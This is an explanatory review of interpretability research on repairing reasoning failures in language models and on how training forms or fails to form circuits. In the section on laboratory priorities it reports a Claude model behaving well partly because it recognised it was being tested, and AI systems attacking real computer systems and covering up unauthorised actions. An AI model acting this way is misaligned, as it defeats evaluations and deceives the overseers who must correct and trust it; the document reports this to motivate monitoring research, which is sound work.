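In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied errors that appear when a question is reworded. They had Qwen3-32B answer multiple-choice questions from ReClor, a logical reasoning test, in their original form and in versions with different vocabulary, different grammar or added irrelevant text. An AI model had screened the rewrites for changes in meaning.

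Hu and colleagues' repair copies the attention output of layer 54 at the last position from the run on the original question into the run on the reworded one. They first tested such transplants, mostly at layer 54, on all rewrites of questions the model could answer, whether or not the rewording had caused an error. They found no clear average benefit across 244 rewrites. Only three of these were failures, and the repair corrected none of them.

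They then noticed in earlier data that the transplant helps when rewording has weakened the right answer but hurts when rewording has strengthened it, because it pulls the model back towards its response to the original wording. They therefore chose layer 54 based only on its effect on failures, and settled the procedure before testing it on 250 new questions. It corrected 13 of 27 failures, while 108 random changes of the same size corrected none. The average effect over all rewordings was still unclear, so this is a repair only for known failures.

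Another limit is that most of the rewrites that failed did so only with the answer options in a particular order. The researchers tested each rewrite with its options in four orders and reran the original question in each order as a new reference. Of the 32 rewrites that failed in at least one order, 28 failed in only one, and none failed in all four. The repair corrected 16 of the 37 failures. Changes taken from other questions with the same correct letter corrected 10 in 148 attempts, so the repair did more than push the model towards a letter.

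A stored correction can cause an error when the layout of the question changes. When Hu and colleagues moved the options but reused the attention output from the original order as the reference, the model chose the previously correct letter in 400 of 1,614 cases, compared with 8 when they left the activation unchanged. This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the old reference typically changed the activation about five times as much as the new one did.

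This repair needs a wording the model already answers correctly, so, like other transplants, it is more useful for diagnosis than in practice. The experiment shows that information passing through one layer's attention output can determine the answer in almost half of these failures.

### How leading laboratories use this work

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and uses whatever method works, including methods that would not count as mechanistic interpretability.

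One reason is that near-complete explanations still seem far off, while partial ones have already been useful. Another is that researchers can easily mistake better technical scores for progress. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, but learned little about whether that accuracy was useful for anything. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false. Nanda and colleagues now want each project to have a "proxy task", a measurable test on which success would be evidence of progress towards the larger goal.

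Their main example changes a model's internals but does not correct wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's safety tests, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda used this case to argue for trying simple methods, since steering had worked better there than more complex techniques.

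Nanda and colleagues accept that ambitious reverse-engineering might succeed with more time, and they do not call it useless. One reader objected in the comments that important scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that asking for a clear path to impact could steer researchers away from them. The repairs above partly support both sides. Measuring corrected answers and new errors exposed weaknesses that a high probe score had hidden, but several of the failures remain unexplained, and a practical test alone is not enough to identify their causes.

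A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on a long-term plan to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

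One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. The other reason is that people increasingly need to investigate misbehaviour after it happens. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions. Finding the cause of a failure is valuable to them even when no one can yet repair it inside the model.

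## Evidence from training: failures where the circuit never formed

Run-time repairs can only strengthen, weaken or move what a model already computes. If training never produced the needed computation, there is no head to amplify and no successful run to copy from. A failed repair doesn't prove that the computation is missing, though, because the researchers may have changed the wrong part of the model. Training studies give better evidence, because researchers can check which mechanisms exist in successive saved copies of a model, called checkpoints, and then retrain the model on different data.

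### A circuit that only needs stronger input

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) describes a case where the circuit exists and can do the task, but a prompt with one example gives it too little information. The prompts contained triples of arbitrary words in a pattern such as ABA, and the model had to finish the last triple. Gemma 2 2B was right 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten. Copying the outputs of the circuit's heads from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised accuracy to 88%.

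When the prompt contained no examples, adding a fixed vector that represented the ABA rule raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. When Wessel also ablated the nine heads that retrieve the final word, accuracy fell to 13%. The vector supplied the rule, but without those heads the model usually could not use it to produce the answer. A model that never developed such heads should also gain little accuracy from the vector.

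Checkpoints can show when a circuit forms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes models in which induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before that, the models predicted words from their overall frequency and gained nothing from seeing a sequence twice. The timing alone doesn't show that the heads caused the improvement on repeated sequences, so researchers have also intervened in their formation, for example by building part of the circuit into the architecture.

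An early checkpoint may use different heads from the final model to perform the same function, so looking for the final model's heads in it can be misleading. In three models with about a billion parameters, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared the induction heads present when the circuit first appeared with those present at the end of training. Only about a third of the heads found at either point were present at both.

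### Learning the pairs but not the order

Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, studied transitive inference, such as concluding that A is larger than C because A is larger than B and B is larger than C. They trained small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each prompt used a new random ranking of seven images, A to G, and showed every neighbouring pair with a label for which was larger. Training questions always repeated one of these pairs.

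The models learned to answer questions about neighbouring pairs but not to infer the wider order. They did better than chance on A versus C, but a model can answer that question correctly without using B, because A is never the smaller item in any pair. B versus D is a better test, since each is larger than one neighbour and smaller than the other. The models were at chance on such pairs. Ten runs with different random seeds gave the same result, and adding MLPs didn't help.

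The models had learned an induction circuit, in which second-layer heads found the matching pair in the prompt and copied its label. Geerts and colleagues measured each second-layer head's induction strength, which is its attention to the right example minus its average attention to the wrong ones. They then set the heads' outputs to zero:

- Removing one head at a time did little, except for head 4, whose loss sharply lowered accuracy even though its induction strength was low.
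- Keeping only head 4 and one other head gave an accuracy that rose with the other head's induction strength. (A figure caption calls the head that was always kept head 0, which is probably a slip.)

These ablations show how the models answered the questions they could answer, but they cannot directly show that a mechanism for ordering the items was absent. The evidence for its absence is the chance-level accuracy and an analysis of the last layer, where the two main directions of variation did not separate pairs such as D–F and F–D. A probe could have tested for the mechanism more thoroughly.

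Nothing in the training data indicated that the relation was transitive, and matching pairs was enough to answer every training question. Geerts and colleagues therefore treat the result as a sign of what the models tend to learn, not what they are capable of learning. Other kinds of training did produce transitive inference:

| Training | Pairs such as B and D | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| New order in each prompt, questions on neighbours only | Chance | Match and copy |
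| New order in each prompt, questions on distant pairs too | Above chance | None reported |
| One fixed order, questions on neighbours only | Above chance | Pairs arranged by distance in the order |
| Linear regression, with no training on rankings | Above chance | Pairs arranged by distance, with no induction circuit |

In the regression task, each prompt gave examples of inputs x and outputs y = Wx, with a new W for each prompt, and the model had to predict the next output. Geerts and colleagues suggest that this task teaches a model to give each item a single score, r. Transitivity then follows, because r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C) imply r(A) > r(C). They did not test this explanation by changing the scores inside the model. The models in the table were also trained separately, so the results show that training can produce the missing computation, but no model that lacked it was repaired.

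Large pretrained models may already have something similar. Every model tested except the smallest gave better answers when asked to imagine the items on a number line than when asked to imagine a circle. The circle could be a misleading hint, which would explain part of that gap.

### Narrow circuits and the data that produce them

A circuit can also form for a narrower rule than the task seems to require. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) trained a small transformer on made-up functions. If B means blue and D means pink, an example might show that "B S D" produces "pink blue pink". The model then has to apply S to other symbols. It solved 94% of new problems correctly. Its circuit matches each colour in the example to the argument that supplied it, assigns the new symbols to those positions, and outputs the result.

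In training, the function symbol always came second. When the researchers moved it to the front, as in "S B D", accuracy fell to chance. The same heads were still there, but they relied on a position that no longer held the function symbol. Restoring their usual outputs would first require determining the new layout.

Training data can influence which of several mechanisms a model learns. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) links the choice between a shortcut and a general copying mechanism to how much the distance to a trigger token varies in the training data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, try to calculate the right change to the data in advance. They estimate a matrix χ, which describes how much each internal measurement would shift if a given kind of example became slightly more common. For a desired internal change Δμ, the smallest suitable change in the data is

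Δh = χ⁺ Δμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ

In a language model with 3 million parameters, weighting some tokens more or less heavily this way sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of the induction circuit. Wang and Murfet also trained models to judge sequences of brackets. A model could score perfectly on the training data either by checking that the brackets nested properly or by only counting both kinds. Sequences that almost nested properly, or had almost equal numbers of both brackets, differed most in how they affected the two methods. Adjusting the training data accordingly changed how many models learned each method.

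Other changes to the data affect only when a circuit forms. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) ranks training examples by their influence on chosen attention heads. Deleting influential examples delayed or suppressed the formation of induction heads, and adding more such examples sped it up, but the heads eventually reached similar strength either way. A circuit missing at one checkpoint may therefore form later in training.

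### How analogy emerges

Lee and colleagues could repair some failed analogies in pretrained models by copying vectors, so those models had at least part of the mechanism. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how such a mechanism develops. They trained transformers, usually with one layer and one attention head, on two groups of made-up entities. Each entity in one group had a counterpart in the other, and the relations among entities were the same in both groups. A special token, f, marked questions about an entity's counterpart. The researchers left some of these questions out of training, so the model had to infer the answers from the entities' relations.

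The model first memorised the training facts, then learned to combine two relations, and only later solved the held-out analogies. Solving them depended on two changes inside the model.

The first was structural alignment, in which the vectors of counterparts moved closer together. Minegishi and colleagues measured this with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between counterparts:

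E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², over all pairs of counterparts i and j

The energy fell substantially before accuracy on analogies improved. The model then applied the mapping by addition. The attention head copied the source entity's vector into the position of f, where adding it to f gave roughly the target (e_target ≈ e_source + f). Attention from f to the source began to rise before accuracy did, while the match between f and the required shift rose along with accuracy.

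The ability to solve analogies was much more fragile than the ability to combine relations:

| Condition | Effect on analogies |
|---|---|
| Only 100 kinds of relation | Never learned |
| 1,000 kinds of relation | Learned, then lost |
| 90% of analogies held out | Never learned |
| Many relations missing from the training data | Never learned |
| Weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights) of 0.01 or 0.1 | Learned sooner |
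| Weight decay of 1 | Never learned, though combining relations still worked |
| Vectors of length 64 | Almost never learned |
| Vectors of length 128 or 256 | Learned more often than at 64 or 512 |

Deeper models also did worse at first, and a four-layer model showed little alignment, but a better learning rate brought their accuracy back up. A failure can therefore come from the training settings even when the data and architecture are adequate. In the case where the ability disappeared, the energy rose again as accuracy fell, so an analogy error late in training could mean a mechanism has broken down.

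Most of this evidence is correlational, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. The energy is also an imperfect measure of alignment. If every pair of counterparts differed by the same long vector f, the mapping would work perfectly but the energy would be high. In pretrained Gemma 2 models, the energy fell in the later layers as the right answer became more likely, but the researchers didn't test whether changing the alignment would change the answer.

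### Missing computation, missing content or the wrong source

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, separate three kinds of failure that call for different training:

- In a Circuit failure, the prompt clearly contains the answer, but the model has no working way to read it.
- In a Store failure, the answer isn't in the prompt and the model can't supply it from memory.
- In a Use failure, the information is available, but the wrong source or value determines the answer.

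To tell the three categories apart, researchers remove or swap the possible sources of the answer and see what changes. Here "circuit" is a label for a missing computation, and the categories don't correspond to separate parts of the model.

The computation they track has three steps. After "dax 7, wug 4, dax", the model should write "7". Binding links each number to the word before it, matching uses the second "dax" to find the right number, and transport copies that number to the output. These roughly correspond to relation recognition, comparison and payload transfer. For each attention head, Chen and colleagues measured:

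- Binding, as attention from each value to its own key, minus the average attention at other distances.
- Matching, as attention from the query to the right value, minus attention to the wrong one.
- Transport, as (W_OV x₊ − W_OV x₋) · (u₊ − u₋), where x₊ and x₋ are the vectors at the right and wrong values, and u₊ and u₋ are the directions that raise their logits.

Binding became usable before matching did. None of the top heads at 0.3 billion tokens were among the top eight at the end of training.

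To help matching form sooner, the researchers reordered the training data of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They started with examples that exercised binding and matching together, followed by examples that mainly exercised matching. This early curriculum took up 1.2 billion of the 100 billion training tokens. They chose the examples with the ranking method from *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. Rankings from a model whose matching was still forming worked better than those from a more fully trained one.

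The table shows how many of 272 difficult cases counted as Circuit failures at each point.

| Training tokens | Ordinary order | Early curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 37 | 50 |
| 0.6 billion | 9 | 1 |
| 1.2 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 100 billion | 2 | 0 |

The curriculum removed these failures sooner, but ordinary training also removed them within about 1% of the full run. The lasting benefit was small. In one run of each kind, final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 12.50 with the curriculum and 12.56 without it. Most of the remaining errors had other causes, so more training on the circuit would probably not have fixed them.

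### Practice in using known facts

To separate Store from Use failures, Chen and colleagues selected 512 facts that the finished model had stored but didn't use reliably. For these facts, the model preferred the right answer when given only a short question, but preferred it less strongly when background text without the answer came first. They then trained four copies of the model for another 25 million tokens each. "Writing" repeated the fact itself, and "practice" prompted the model for it after the background text. The control copy received the same kinds of exercises with other facts.

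| Extra training | Accuracy | Facts correct, of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 82.0% | 420 |
| Writing | 84.0% | 430 |
| Practice | 93.4% | 478 |
| Both | 95.3% | 488 |

Practice gained 58 facts over the control, and writing gained only 10. This is good evidence that the model mainly needed help using these facts rather than relearning them. But the test only measured whether the model preferred the right answer to one wrong alternative, so guessing would score 50%, and the model might still write something else when answering freely. The test prompt was new, but the facts and background texts were the same as in practice, so this doesn't show that practice on some facts helps a model use others.

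Writing new content into the model worked only partly. Chen and colleagues trained the model on 128 invented associations and measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The average rose from −0.075 to −0.038, while training on swapped pairs lowered it to −0.129. The model had learned something about which items belonged together, but on average it still slightly favoured the wrong answer.

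### When sources conflict

Some questions have one answer in the prompt and another in the model's memory. A passage might state that Rome is the capital of France, and the instruction tells the model either to follow the passage or to answer from memory. Chen and colleagues counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model chose "Rome" under one instruction and "Paris" under the other. A model that ignored the instruction would get only one prompt right in each pair and score zero.

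They trained the model on both instructions for the same fact. The model then got 13.8% of pairs right on new facts with familiar wording, compared with 9.4% when each training fact came with only one instruction and 4.3% after ordinary training. It still followed the passage much more reliably (73.5%) than its own knowledge (39.7%).

In a separate experiment, a 350-million-parameter model went through the early curriculum, then writing, then paired practice. On 640 facts that the practice stage had left out, it got 5.3% of pairs right. The figure was 3.4% without the early curriculum, 1.4% when the writing stage taught other facts, and 1.0% with ordinary training throughout. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that each stage contributes.

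The paper compares the early curriculum with the ordinary order using nine losses for each, given to six decimal places. Every difference between the corresponding losses is a round number, such as 0.020000 or 0.080000. Two separately trained models would almost never differ this neatly, so at least one set of losses was probably not measured directly. The comparison needs to be repeated to test the claim that the early curriculum helps the later stages.

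The paired training also failed to carry over to new wording. When instructions were phrased differently from those in training, the model got 5.5% of pairs right, compared with 7.0% after ordinary training. Using 32 templates instead of three gave 3.0% against 2.4%, and using ten times as many groups of facts gave 3.0% against 6.7%. Choosing long training documents in which distant text helps prediction made the model follow the passage slightly more often when it should, but use its own knowledge slightly less often when it should. Chen and colleagues conclude that training can strengthen a source's influence without teaching the model when to rely on it.
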